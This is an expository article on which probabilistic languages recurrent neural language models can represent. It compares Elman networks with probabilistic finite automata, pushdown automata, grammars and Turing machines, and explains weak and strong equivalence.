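# Which probabilistic languages recurrent neural language models can represent

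## What does it mean for a neural network to represent a probabilistic language?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and summarizes what it has processed in a fixed-length vector called the hidden state. A recurrent neural language model also uses the hidden state to compute a probability for each symbol that could come next. A probabilistic language is a collection of strings, each with a probability. A network represents the language if some choice of weights makes it give every string exactly its probability in the language, even if training would never find those weights.

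### Strings and the stop symbol

An alphabet $\Sigma$ is a finite, non-empty set of symbols. In a commercial language model the symbols are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, but two or three letters are enough for most theorems. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all strings over $\Sigma$, including the empty string $\varepsilon$. A language model $p$ assigns a probability to every string in $\Sigma^*$. If these probabilities add up to one, the model is called tight. A semimeasure assigns non-negative weights whose total is at most one.

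No one can write such an assignment down as a table. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens there are some $10^{470}$ sequences of a hundred tokens, by the count in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Language models therefore break a string's probability into next-symbol probabilities. Write $y_{<t}$ for the first $t-1$ symbols of a string $y = y_1 \cdots y_T$, and add to the alphabet a stop symbol, EOS (end of sequence). Then

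$$p(y) = p(\text{EOS} \mid y)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

The probability of the string $ab$ is the probability of starting with $a$, times the probability of $b$ after $a$, times the probability of stopping after $ab$. Without the last factor, the product would be the probability that a string begins with $ab$, which is at least as large as the probability of $ab$ itself.

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) proves that every tight language model factorises into next-symbol distributions. Let $\pi(y)$ be the total probability of all strings that begin with $y$, so that $\pi(\varepsilon) = 1$. Set $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \pi(y_{\le t})/\pi(y_{<t})$ and $p(\text{EOS} \mid y) = p(y)/\pi(y)$. When these are multiplied together, the $\pi$ terms cancel and leave $p(y)$. However, not every set of next-symbol distributions defines a tight language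 model. If the probability of EOS is zero after every prefix, each next-symbol distribution is valid, but every finite string gets probability zero.

### The Elman network

Most of the theory concerns the simplest recurrent design, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990. Its hidden state is a vector $h_t$ of $D$ numbers. It starts from a fixed vector $h_0$, and each symbol $y_t$ changes it by the rule

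$$h_t = \alpha\big(U h_{t-1} + V r(y_t) + b\big).$$

Here $r(y_t)$ is a vector that stands for the symbol, $U$ and $V$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a vector of constants, and $\alpha$ is an activation function applied to each entry separately. The next-symbol distribution comes from the state before the symbol arrives:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \rho\big(E h_{t-1} + d\big)_{y_t}.$$

The output matrix $E$ and the constants $d$ turn the hidden state into one score for each symbol and one for EOS, and the output projection $\rho$ turns the scores into probabilities. The network computes these probabilities deterministically. The only random step is drawing a symbol from the distribution, and that symbol is then fed back in as the next input.

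Three activation functions recur in the proofs.

- The Heaviside function gives 1 if $x > 0$ and 0 otherwise. Every hidden value is then a single bit, and the network has at most $2^D$ hidden states.
- The saturated sigmoid gives 0 below 0, $x$ itself between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1. In the middle range it passes a number through unchanged, so a hidden value can hold a long string of digits.
- The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, gives $\max(0, x)$ and has no ceiling.

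These activation functions are closely related. The difference $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ equals the saturated sigmoid for every $x$, and it equals the Heaviside function whenever $x$ is an integer. Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024), in *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs*, use the integer case to convert their Heaviside constructions into ReLU networks of twice the size. The ordinary sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ also approximates the Heaviside function when its inputs stay far from zero.

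### Softmax and sparsemax

The usual output projection is the softmax,

$$\text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

Softmax gives every symbol and EOS a positive probability after every prefix, because the exponential of a finite number is positive. The probability of a string is a product of finitely many of these probabilities, so it is also positive. The support of a softmax network with finite scores, meaning the set of strings with probability above zero, is therefore all of $\Sigma^*$. Such a network cannot exactly represent a language model that gives any string zero probability, such as one that generates only balanced brackets.

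Theorists get round this in two ways. One is to admit scores of $-\infty$, which softmax turns into probability zero. The other is the sparsemax, which picks the probability vector nearest to the scores:

$$\text{sparsemax}(x) = \arg\min_{q} \lVert q - x \rVert_2^2,$$

where $q$ ranges over vectors with non-negative entries that sum to one. The scores $(2, 0)$ become roughly $(0.88, 0.12)$ under softmax and exactly $(1, 0)$ under sparsemax. If the scores already form a probability vector, sparsemax leaves them alone. Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, use both devices. To hit a target distribution, they write the probabilities themselves into $E$ for sparsemax, or their logarithms for softmax, with $\log 0 = -\infty$.

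### Why a set of strings is not enough

Classical formal language theory is about recognisers, which accept or reject each string and so define a set of strings. Much of the older literature on neural networks is about which sets they can recognise. These results don't necessarily apply to language models, which assign probabilities to strings.

A recurrent network over the one-letter alphabet $\{a\}$ can count the symbols so far with a single number as its hidden state, where $h_0 = 0$ and $h_t = \text{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + 1)$. If all output weights are zero, softmax gives $a$ and EOS probability ½ each at every step, so $p(a^n) = 2^{-(n+1)}$, where $a^n$ is a string of $n$ letters. If the output weights are instead $-1$ for $a$ and $+1$ for EOS, as in an example from the notes by Cotterell and colleagues, the network gives EOS probability $1/(1+e^{-2n})$ after $n$ symbols, which quickly approaches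 one as $n$ grows.

| String | Output weights zero | Output weights −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a$ | 0.25 | 0.4404 |
| $aa$ | 0.125 | 0.0585 |
| $aaa$ | 0.0625 | 0.0011 |

Both models have the same support, every string of $a$'s, and a recogniser for that set needs only one state. The distributions differ in kind, however. Take any machine with finitely many states and fixed probabilities on its moves, and let $m$ be its smallest non-zero probability. If it can produce $a^n$ at all, some path does so with probability at least $m^{n+2}$: one factor for the starting state, $n$ for the moves and one for stopping. In the second network the probability of $a^n$ is at most $e^{-n(n-1)}$, which drops below $m^{n+2}$ for large $n$ whatever $m$ is. So a one-state machine can reproduce the first model, and no finite-state machine can reproduce the second. (Swap softmax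 for sparsemax in the second network and the support itself shrinks, to $\varepsilon$ and $a$ with probability ½ each.)

Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2023), in *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*, say that describing language models as sets is "in some sense, a category error". Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, point out the reverse mismatch in experiments. Researchers often test claims about recognition by training networks to predict the next symbol or to map strings to strings, tasks that the theorems about recognisers were not meant to cover.

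The difference between recognising strings and assigning them probabilities also affects how whole classes of models compare. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) compares a class of transformers with finite automata that cannot count in cycles. As recognisers, the deterministic and non-deterministic versions of these automata are equally powerful. When their transitions carry probabilities, the non-deterministic ones can do more, and the transformers match only the deterministic ones. Some results about recognisers do hold for language models, but each needs its own proof. For example, these transformers cannot recognise whether a string contains an even number of a given symbol, and the paper shows that this limitation persists when they are used as language models.

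### Precision and time

A hidden value that can store arbitrarily many digits can store an arbitrarily long memory, so theorems have to state how many digits they permit. Svete, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*, define the precision of a network on a string $y$ as the number of bits needed to write its hidden values as fractions:

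$$\psi(y) = \max_{d}\ \min_{p/q\, =\, h(y)_d} \lceil \log_2 p \rceil + \lceil \log_2 q \rceil.$$

The minimum picks the shortest fraction for each hidden value, and the maximum picks the hidden value that needs the most bits. The important property is how $\psi$ grows with the length $|y|$.

- Constant precision: $\psi(y) \le C$ for every string. Heaviside networks are of this kind.
- Logarithmic precision: $\psi(y) \le C \log_2 |y|$ for all long enough strings. The counter above qualifies, since writing the number $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits.
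- Linear precision: $\psi(y) \le C|y|$ for all long enough strings. A hidden value that starts at 1 and halves at each symbol reaches $2^{-n}$, which takes $n$ bits.
- Unbounded precision: no function of $|y|$ limits $\psi(y)$.

Although there are only finitely many strings of each length, the last case arises when the number of computation steps does not depend on the length of the string. A network is real-time if it emits exactly one symbol at every computation step, as deployed recurrent models do. A network that is not real-time can also emit $\varepsilon$, the empty string. This updates the hidden state without adding to the output, so the network can take any number of computation steps between two visible symbols.

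The probability of a string is then a sum over all the ways of interleaving empty steps with its symbols. Suppose a network over $\{a\}$ emits $\varepsilon$ with probability ½, $a$ with ¼ and EOS with ¼ at every step. It outputs the empty string with probability $\tfrac14(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \cdots) = \tfrac12$, and $a^n$ with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$, the same as the first model in the table. The empty steps don't let the network represent a new distribution here because it does no useful computation during them.

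If all the weights are rational and the activation function is one of the three above, each step adds at most a fixed number of bits to the numerators and denominators of the hidden values. A real-time network of this sort therefore needs at most linear precision. Networks with the same kinds of weights and activation functions can exceed that only if they take empty steps.

### Upper and lower bounds

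The answer depends on these assumptions. Some researchers conclude that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation, and others that they are no more powerful than finite automata. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, trace the conflict to different models of arithmetic and hold that both conclusions are true. They study recognition, but the same split appears when networks assign probabilities to strings.

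Results about what a family of networks can represent are stated as bounds. An upper bound is a class that contains every language model the networks can represent. To prove one, we take an arbitrary network and build a machine in the class that assigns each string the same probability as the network does. A lower bound is a class in which the networks can represent every language model, though they may represent others too. To prove one, we show how to set a network's weights to match any given machine in the class. If the same class is both an upper and a lower bound, it contains exactly the language models the family can represent. The wording in the literature can mislead. The introduction to *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* uses the phrase "(upper) bound" for a construction that gives a lower bound, as the paper's title and discussion section indicate.

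A bound is proved under particular assumptions, but it sometimes holds under others. Allowing more precision or empty steps can only enlarge the set of languages a family of networks can represent, so a lower bound still holds after such a change, but an upper bound may not. An upper bound for networks with empty steps also holds for real-time networks, because a real-time network is a network that is allowed empty steps but always gives $\varepsilon$ probability zero.

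The type of arithmetic affects what a network can represent. Nowak and colleagues study diagonal state-space models, recurrent networks in which each hidden value depends only on its own previous value and the input. With non-negative multipliers and floating-point arithmetic, these networks cannot track a count modulo an even number. With unsigned integers, they can do so for every even number. A proof that a network can or cannot do something in exact arithmetic therefore may not hold on a real chip.

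## Which probabilistic machines are the networks compared with?

Researchers bound what recurrent language models can represent by comparing them with abstract machines from the theory of computation. Each machine has finitely many states. A finite automaton has no other memory, a pushdown automaton also has a stack, and a Turing machine also has an unlimited tape. To turn one of these machines into a language model, we attach probabilities to its moves and let it generate strings instead of accepting or rejecting them.

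### Finite automata

A probabilistic finite automaton (PFSA) starts in state $q$ with probability $\lambda(q)$. In each state it either stops, with probability $\rho(q)$, or emits a symbol and moves to a next state. For every state, the probability of stopping and the probabilities of all the moves add up to one. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, including those of the start and the stop. Several paths can emit the same string, and the probability of the string is their sum. If $T^{(y)}$ is the matrix whose entry $(q, q')$ is the probability of emitting $y$ and moving from $q$ to $q'$, then

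$$p(y_1 \cdots y_T) = \lambda^\top\, T^{(y_1)} \cdots T^{(y_T)}\, \rho.$$

Svete and Cotterell give a small example. From its initial state the automaton emits $a$ and moves to state 1 or state 2, with probability ½ each. State 1 emits $b$ with probability 0.9 and stays where it is, or emits $c$ with probability 0.1. State 2 has the reverse preference, 0.1 for $b$ and 0.9 for $c$. After $c$ the automaton stops. Two paths emit the string $ab^nc$, one through each state, so

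$$p(ab^nc) = 0.05 \cdot 0.9^n + 0.45 \cdot 0.1^n.$$

The factor 0.05 is the chance of entering state 1, ½, times the chance that state 1 emits $c$, 0.1. For state 2 the same product is ½ times 0.9, or 0.45.

A PFSA is deterministic if it has a single initial state and each symbol leads from each state to at most one next state. Every string then has at most one path, so its probability is a single product. If we delete state 2 from the example and give the first move probability one, we get a deterministic PFSA with $p(ab^nc) = 0.9^n \cdot 0.1$. An $n$-gram model, which predicts each symbol from the $n-1$ symbols before it, is also a deterministic PFSA. Its states are the possible sequences of those $n-1$ symbols.

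Empty steps do not give a PFSA any more power. Icard (2019), in *Calibrating Generative Models*, collects the probabilities of the empty steps in a matrix $L$. Summing over runs of empty steps of every length gives $I + L + L^2 + \cdots = (I-L)^{-1}$, and we can multiply this matrix into the ordinary moves to remove the empty steps. A PFSA with rational weights also gives every string a rational probability, because multiplying and inverting rational matrices produces only rational numbers.

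### An automaton with no deterministic equivalent

Without probabilities, deterministic finite automata recognize the same languages as non-deterministic ones. A deterministic automaton can simulate a non-deterministic one by tracking the set of states the other could be in. If the original has $N$ states, there are at most $2^N$ such sets, so the new automaton is also finite. The support of the example above is the set of strings $ab^nc$, which a deterministic automaton with three states accepts exactly.

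Sets of states are not enough once the moves have probabilities, because the next symbol depends on how probable each state is. After the prefix $ab^n$, the automaton of Svete and Cotterell is in state 2 with probability $0.1^n/(0.9^n + 0.1^n) = 1/(1+9^n)$. The chance that $c$ comes next is therefore

$$p(c \mid ab^n) = \frac{0.9^n \cdot 0.1 + 0.1^n \cdot 0.9}{0.9^n + 0.1^n} = 0.1 + \frac{0.8}{1 + 9^n}.$$

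| Prefix | Chance of being in state 2 | Chance that $c$ comes next |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $ab$ | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| $abb$ | 0.0122 | 0.1098 |
| $abbb$ | 0.0014 | 0.1011 |

The chance of $c$ falls with every further $b$, so no value occurs twice. Suppose a deterministic PFSA with $N$ states gave every string the same probability as the example does. Because the string probabilities add up to one, the PFSA would have to eventually stop with probability one from every state it can reach, so the weight on a state's $c$-move would be the true chance of $c$ at that point. The PFSA would be in exactly one state after each prefix, so it could produce at most $N$ different chances of $c$. But the prefixes $a, ab, \dots, ab^N$ require $N+1$, so no deterministic PFSA matches the example.

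Svete and Cotterell explain this more briefly by noting that the sum of two terms does not reduce to a single product for arbitrary $n$. Svete and colleagues cite Mohri (1997) and Buchsbaum, Giancarlo and Westbrook (2000) for the general fact that some PFSAs have no deterministic equivalent. Even when a deterministic equivalent exists, it can need exponentially more states than the original, a result Svete and Cotterell also take from Buchsbaum and colleagues. The difference between deterministic and nondeterministic PFSAs matters for networks because the hidden state of an Elman network, like the state of a deterministic automaton, depends only on the previous state and the symbol.

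### Context-free grammars and pushdown automata

A context-free grammar generates strings by rewriting. It uses placeholders called non-terminals, and each of its rules replaces one non-terminal by a sequence of symbols and non-terminals. In a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) every rule has a probability, and the rules for any one non-terminal have probabilities that add up to one. The grammar

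$$S \to aSb \ \ (\tfrac12), \qquad S \to \varepsilon \ \ (\tfrac12)$$

generates $a^nb^n$ with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. No PFSA can do this, since it would have to count the $a$'s with a fixed number of states.

A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, a memory in which only the top is accessible. Each move can depend on the top of the stack, remove symbols from the stack, add others to it, and emit a symbol or nothing. In the probabilistic version, the probabilities of the moves available in any situation add up to one. To generate the same distribution, the automaton repeatedly chooses between two moves with probability ½ each. Either it emits $a$ and puts a marker on the stack, or it switches to a second state without emitting anything. In the second state, it emits one $b$ for each marker it removes and stops when the stack is empty.

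Abney, McAllester and Pereira (1999) proved the standard theorem, given in the notes by Cotterell and colleagues, that PCFGs and probabilistic pushdown automata generate the same distributions. Icard found that the theorem fails when all weights must be rational, because converting an automaton to a grammar requires solving polynomial equations whose solutions may be irrational.

His counterexample generates only the strings $a$ and $aa$. In terms of a pushdown automaton, it emits an $a$ and then, with probability ½ each, stops or puts one marker on the stack. While the stack is not empty, each further step adds a marker with probability ¼, removes one with probability ½, or emits a second $a$ and stops with probability ¼. If the stack becomes empty, the automaton stops. Let $x$ be the probability that it eventually removes a given marker without emitting the second $a$. Either it removes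 the marker at once, or it adds another and then has to remove both, so

$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 x^2, \qquad x = 2 - \sqrt2 \approx 0.586.$$

The automaton therefore generates $a$ with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x = (3-\sqrt2)/2 \approx 0.793$ and $aa$ with probability $(\sqrt2-1)/2 \approx 0.207$.

A PCFG with rational rules cannot reproduce these numbers. Suppose a grammar is tight and generates finitely many strings, none of them empty. A non-terminal that can never produce a symbol must then derive the empty string with probability one, so we can delete it. After this, no intermediate string is longer than the longest finished string, so there are only finitely many of them. A PFSA with one state for each intermediate string generates the same distribution, and its probabilities are rational.

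Icard also states this result for semimeasures, where it is false. A counterexample is the grammar in which $S$ always becomes $aY$, and $Y$ becomes $YY$ with probability ¼, vanishes with probability ½, and otherwise becomes a non-terminal that no rule can rewrite. The only string this grammar generates is $a$, and its probability is $2 - \sqrt2$. The mistake does not affect the separation, because the distribution over $a$ and $aa$ is tight.

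### One regular support and a distribution beyond every PFSA

A PCFG can have exactly the strings $a^nb^n$ as its support, but a PFSA cannot. Over a one-letter alphabet, PCFGs and PFSAs do not differ in this way. By Parikh's theorem, as *The Parikh Property for Weighted Context-Free Grammars* (2018) states it, every context-free language has the same letter counts as some regular language, meaning one that a finite automaton recognises. For example, the strings $a^nb^n$ have the same letter counts as the strings $(ab)^n$. When there is only one letter, two strings with the same count are the same string, so every context-free language is regular.

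With probabilities the two classes differ even over one letter. Consider the grammar

$$S \to SS \ \ (p), \qquad S \to a \ \ (1-p), \qquad 0 < p < 1.$$

Its support is every non-empty string of $a$'s, which a two-state automaton accepts. To derive $a^n$, the grammar applies the first rule $n-1$ times and the second $n$ times. Each derivation is a binary tree with $n$ leaves, and the number of these trees is the Catalan number $C_{n-1}$, where $C_k = \frac{1}{k+1}\binom{2k}{k}$. Hence

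$$p(a^n) = C_{n-1}\, p^{\,n-1}(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = \tfrac12$ the first four probabilities are $\tfrac12, \tfrac18, \tfrac1{16}$ and $\tfrac5{128}$.

Icard's method for showing that no PFSA produces such numbers is to pack the whole distribution into one function, the probability generating function $G(z) = \sum_n p(a^n) z^n$. A PFSA with $N$ states and one letter has a single transition matrix $T$, and $p(a^n) = \lambda^\top T^n \rho$. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, $T$ satisfies its own characteristic equation, so $T^N$ is a combination of lower powers of $T$. It follows that there are constants $c_0, \dots, c_{N-1}$ with

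$$p(a^{n+N}) = c_0\, p(a^n) + c_1\, p(a^{n+1}) + \cdots + c_{N-1}\, p(a^{n+N-1})$$

for every $n$. If we multiply $G(z)$ by the polynomial $1 - c_{N-1}z - \cdots - c_0 z^N$, all but finitely many terms cancel. So $G$ is a quotient of two polynomials, which is to say that it is rational.

The generating function of the grammar can be read off its rules. A string comes either from two independent strings, with probability $p$, or from a single $a$:

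$$G(z) = p\,G(z)^2 + (1-p)z, \qquad G(z) = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 4p(1-p)z}}{2p}.$$

If $G$ were rational, the square root would be too. But the square of a rational function has even degree (numerator degree minus denominator degree), and $1 - 4p(1-p)z$ has degree one. So no PFSA generates this distribution for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, even with real-valued weights, since the argument doesn't assume the weights are rational.

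Icard's own version replaces the first rule with $S \to aSS$ and gives each rule probability ½. The rule $aSS$ adds one pending non-terminal and the rule $a$ removes one, so the length of the string is the time a fair random walk starting at 1 takes to reach 0. The string $a^{2k+1}$ has probability $C_k 2^{-(2k+1)}$.

The number of derivations per string is essential here. Bhattiprolu, Gordon and Viswanathan (2017), as reported by Icard, proved that if the number of derivations of a one-letter string grows only polynomially with its length, some PFSA generates the same distribution as the PCFG. Catalan numbers grow exponentially, by a factor that approaches four at each step. This growth makes no difference to an unweighted automaton, which only has to establish that at least one derivation exists.

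### Two stacks and Turing machines

A probabilistic two-stack automaton (2PDA) has the same kind of control as a pushdown automaton but two stacks instead of one. The second stack lets it generate languages that no PCFG can. For example, a 2PDA can start with two markers on its first stack and choose between two actions with probability ½ each. It either emits one $a$ per marker and stops, or doubles the markers and chooses again. To double them, it pushes two markers onto the second stack for each one it pops from the first, then moves them all back. This 2PDA generates $a^{2^k}$ with probability $2^{-k}$ for $k = 1, 2, \dots$. The set of these strings is not regular, so by Parikh's theorem no PCFG can have it as its support.

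Nowak and colleagues define a probabilistic Turing machine (PTM) with two tapes. It can read, write and move in either direction on the working tape, but can only add symbols to the end of the output tape. At every step it picks one of two transition functions with probability ½ each, and it halts when it reaches its final state. A path that halts after $n$ steps has probability $2^{-n}$, and the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all halting paths that output it. A PTM can also run the doubling procedure. It writes two markers on the working tape, flips a coin, and either copies the markers to the output tape as $a$'s or doubles them and flips again.

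The 2PDA and the PTM have the same power. To simulate a tape, the automaton keeps the symbol under the head on top of the first stack, with everything to its right below it, and everything to the left of the head on the second stack. To move the head one cell to the right, it moves the top symbol of the first stack to the second. Allowing rational probabilities instead of only fair coin flips adds no power either. To choose among three options with equal probability, a machine can flip two fair coins, assign three of the four outcomes to the options, and flip both again if the fourth comes up.

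The comparisons with networks also need restricted versions of these machines. A 2PDA is deterministic in its output if the state, the top of the first stack and the emitted symbol, which may be $\varepsilon$, together fix the next move. It can still choose at random between an empty step and a visible symbol. The doubling machine is of this type if we merge its choice to stop doubling with the emission of the first $a$. Nowak and colleagues call a 2PDA deterministic only if, in addition, an empty step has probability one whenever it is possible. A deterministic 2PDA with no empty steps is a real-time deterministic 2PDA. The doubling machine is neither, because its empty step has probability ½ when it chooses whether to stop doubling. The same restrictions also apply to Turing machines.

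### Which semimeasures Turing machines define

Icard proves that PTMs define exactly the enumerable semimeasures. A semimeasure is enumerable if, for each string, some program prints an endless, never-decreasing list of rational numbers that converges to the string's weight. The program need not indicate how close any number is to that weight.

One direction is easy. To approximate the weight that a PTM gives to a string, we run the machine on every sequence of at most $i$ coin flips, add up the probabilities of the runs that have halted with that string, and let $i$ grow. The sum never decreases and converges to that weight.

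Conversely, any enumerable semimeasure can be generated by a PTM. The machine alternates among the programs that approximate the strings' weights. Whenever an approximation increases, the machine assigns that string the next unused interval between 0 and 1, with a length equal to the increase. If the first increases are ¼ for $a$, ½ for $b$ and another ⅛ for $a$, then $a$ gets the intervals from 0 to ¼ and from ¾ to ⅞, and $b$ gets the one between them. Meanwhile the machine flips coins to produce the binary digits of a random number. As soon as the digits so far place the number inside an assigned interval, the machine outputs that interval's string and halts. Each string therefore appears with a probability equal to the total length of its intervals, which is its weight. If the weights add up to less than one, the number can fall in the part that is never assigned to any string, and the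 machine then runs forever.

Enumerable weights may be impossible to compute. A PTM can generate a random program, run it, and output $a$ if the program halts. The weight of $a$ is then a version of Gregory Chaitin's halting probability. Running more programs for longer gives better approximations from below, but no algorithm can bound the weight from above with arbitrary accuracy, since such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

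If a probabilistic Turing machine halts with probability one, the probabilities of its output strings add up to one. Any string's probability can then be bounded from above using lower bounds on the probabilities of all the others, so every probability can be computed to any accuracy. Icard concludes that these machines define exactly the computable probability distributions.

Icard shows that if a PTM sometimes fails to halt, dividing every weight by the total can give a distribution that no PTM defines. Suppose a PTM gives $a$ a weight $w$ that is enumerable but not computable, and gives $aa$ a rational weight $r$. Rescaling makes the probability of $a$ equal to $w/(w+r)$. If a PTM defined the rescaled distribution, this probability would be computable, because the distribution is tight. We could then compute $w$ from this probability and $r$, contradicting the assumption that $w$ is not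 computable.

### Icard's hierarchy

The Chomsky–Schützenberger hierarchy ranks grammars by the sets of strings they generate, from regular grammars at the bottom to unrestricted ones, which are equivalent to Turing machines, at the top. Icard ranks the distributions that grammars with rational probabilities define. Generating functions separate several of the levels. A regular grammar, which is equivalent to a PFSA, always has a rational generating function. A PCFG always has an algebraic one, meaning that the function solves a polynomial equation, as the Catalan example solves a quadratic one. Some grammars further up have transcendental generating functions, which solve no such equation.

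Icard adds two classes between the context-free and context-sensitive levels. In an indexed grammar, each non-terminal has its own stack, which is copied to the non-terminals that replace it. In a right-linear indexed grammar, a rule introduces at most one non-terminal, at the right-hand end, so there is only one stack. Right-linear indexed grammars generate the same sets of strings as context-free grammars, but with probabilities they can represent distributions that probabilistic context-free grammars cannot, such as the distribution over $a$ and $aa$.

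| Class of probabilistic grammar | Corresponding machine | One-letter distribution it can define |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | PFSA | $p(a^k) = 2^{-k}$ |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton, if weights may be irrational | $p(a^{2k+1}) = C_k 2^{-(2k+1)}$ |
| Right-linear indexed | Pushdown automaton with rational weights (suggested by Icard) | $p(a) = (3-\sqrt2)/2$, $p(aa) = (\sqrt2-1)/2$ |
| Indexed | None given | $p(a^{2^k}) = 2^{-k}$ |
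| Context-sensitive | Turing machine that never erases | $p(a^{k!}) = 2^{-k}$ |
| Unrestricted | PTM and 2PDA | Every enumerable semimeasure |

As sets of strings, the context-sensitive languages include all the context-free ones, but with probabilities, neither class contains the other. The rules of a context-sensitive grammar never shorten a string, so a machine that generates a string of length $n$ uses at most $n+2$ cells of its tape. It can pass through only finitely many configurations, which makes the probability of the string rational for the same reason as in a PFSA. A PCFG can give a string an irrational probability. If $S$ becomes $SS$ with probability ¼, $a$ with probability ¼ and the empty string with probability ½, then the empty string has probability $2 - \sqrt2$. Conversely, context-sensitive grammars can define $p(a^{2^k}) = 2^{-k}$, which PCFGs cannot.

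The Poisson distribution, $p(a^k) = e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$, has the generating function $e^{\lambda z - \lambda}$, which is transcendental, so no PCFG defines it. Context-sensitive grammars cannot define it either, because they assign only rational probabilities. If $p(\varepsilon) = e^{-\lambda}$ and $p(a) = \lambda e^{-\lambda}$ were both rational, their ratio $\lambda$ would be rational too, but $e^{-\lambda}$ is irrational for every non-zero rational $\lambda$. A PTM can define the distribution whenever $\lambda$ is computable. Icard places it at the top level of the hierarchy in his closing discussion, but he also lists the level it needs as an open problem. His theorems do not settle whether an indexed grammar could define it.

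All of these separations are about exact equality. A PFSA can generate any distribution over finitely many strings with rational probabilities, using one path for each string. Given any tight language model, we can keep enough strings to cover all but a little of the probability, round their probabilities to rational numbers, and build a PFSA for the result. Finite automata can therefore approximate the Catalan grammar, the Poisson distribution and every other tight language model as closely as we like, though a closer approximation may need more states.

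## When do two models count as equivalent?

The comparisons so far were about whether two machines give every string the same probability. Nowak and colleagues call this weak equivalence, and they define strong equivalence for theorems that also match the individual computations that produce each string. A halting path is a sequence of moves that ends in the final state. Its weight is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and its yield is the string it emits. Two models are strongly equivalent if we can pair their halting paths one to one so that paired paths have the same weight and yield.

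Strong equivalence implies weak equivalence, because the probability of a string is the sum of the weights of the paths that yield it, and the pairing gives both models' sums the same terms. Two classes of models are equivalent, in either sense, if every model in each class has an equivalent model in the other. A lower bound on what the networks can represent requires only that every machine have an equivalent network.

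### Same probabilities, different paths

Automaton A has a single state, where it emits $a$ and stays with probability ½ or stops with probability ½. Automaton B has two states and starts in state 1. In either state, it stops with probability ½, emits $a$ and moves to state 1 with probability ¼, or emits $a$ and moves to state 2 with probability ¼. Automaton B can emit $a^n$ along $2^n$ paths, each with probability $4^{-n}\cdot\tfrac12$.

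| String | Paths in A | Weight of each | Paths in B | Weight of each | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $a$ | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| $aa$ | 1 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| $aaa$ | 1 | 1/16 | 8 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The automata are weakly equivalent but not strongly equivalent, because one path cannot be paired one-to-one with two. Svete and Cotterell note that infinitely many PFSAs can define the same language model. Among the deterministic PFSAs that define a given language model, there is a unique smallest one, so we can check whether two deterministic PFSAs are weakly equivalent by minimizing both and comparing the results.

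Weakly equivalent models are interchangeable when only the strings and their probabilities matter, as in generating text or computing the likelihood of a corpus. But we can't conclude anything from weak equivalence about how the models arrive at a string. For example, the most probable path for $aaa$ has weight 1/16 in A and 1/128 in B. Strong equivalence preserves the weight of the best path, the number of paths and anything else we can compute from the list of path weights for a string. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) applies the same definition to programs, with derivations in place of paths. A one-to-one match between derivations ensures that rewriting a program neither loses derivations nor creates spurious ones.

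A real-time recurrent network has exactly one path for each string, because the symbols determine all of its hidden states. It can therefore be strongly equivalent only to a machine that also has at most one path per string. A network can match automaton B's probabilities, but not its paths. For this reason, Svete and colleagues use weak equivalence when they match Elman networks to non-deterministic PFSAs. Their network adds up the weights of the automaton's paths in its hidden state. They note that the network itself would have to be non-deterministic to follow the paths one by one.

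Both definitions leave out computations that never halt. Suppose one model stops immediately with probability ½ and otherwise emits $a$ forever, while another stops immediately with probability ½ and otherwise emits $b$ forever. Both models give the empty string probability ½ and every other finite string probability zero, so they are weakly equivalent, even though their outputs differ whenever they don't stop immediately. Weakly equivalent tight models cannot differ in this way, because their string probabilities fix the next-symbol distribution after every prefix that can occur.

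### Simulating a probability of one third with fair coins

The PTMs defined earlier flip a fair coin at every step. Nowak and colleagues also define a version that can choose among any finite number of moves, each with a rational probability, which we can call a rational PTM. Every PTM is a rational PTM, so to prove the two classes weakly equivalent, we only need to show that a PTM can simulate any rational PTM.

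Suppose a rational PTM writes $a$ with probability ⅓ or $b$ with probability ⅔, and then halts. A PTM can do the same by flipping a coin and writing $b$ if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the machine flips again, writes $a$ on heads, and starts over on tails. The probabilities are

$$p(a) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \cdots = \tfrac13, \qquad p(b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{32} + \cdots = \tfrac23.$$

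Zhou, Chen and Bruck (2012) draw this procedure as a loop with two nodes in *Synthesis of Stochastic Flow Networks*. The procedure is an instance of Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao's general method (1976), which derives the sequences of flips from the binary digits of the probabilities. In binary, ⅓ is 0.010101…, and each 1 in position $k$ becomes a sequence of $k$ flips that ends in the outcome $a$.

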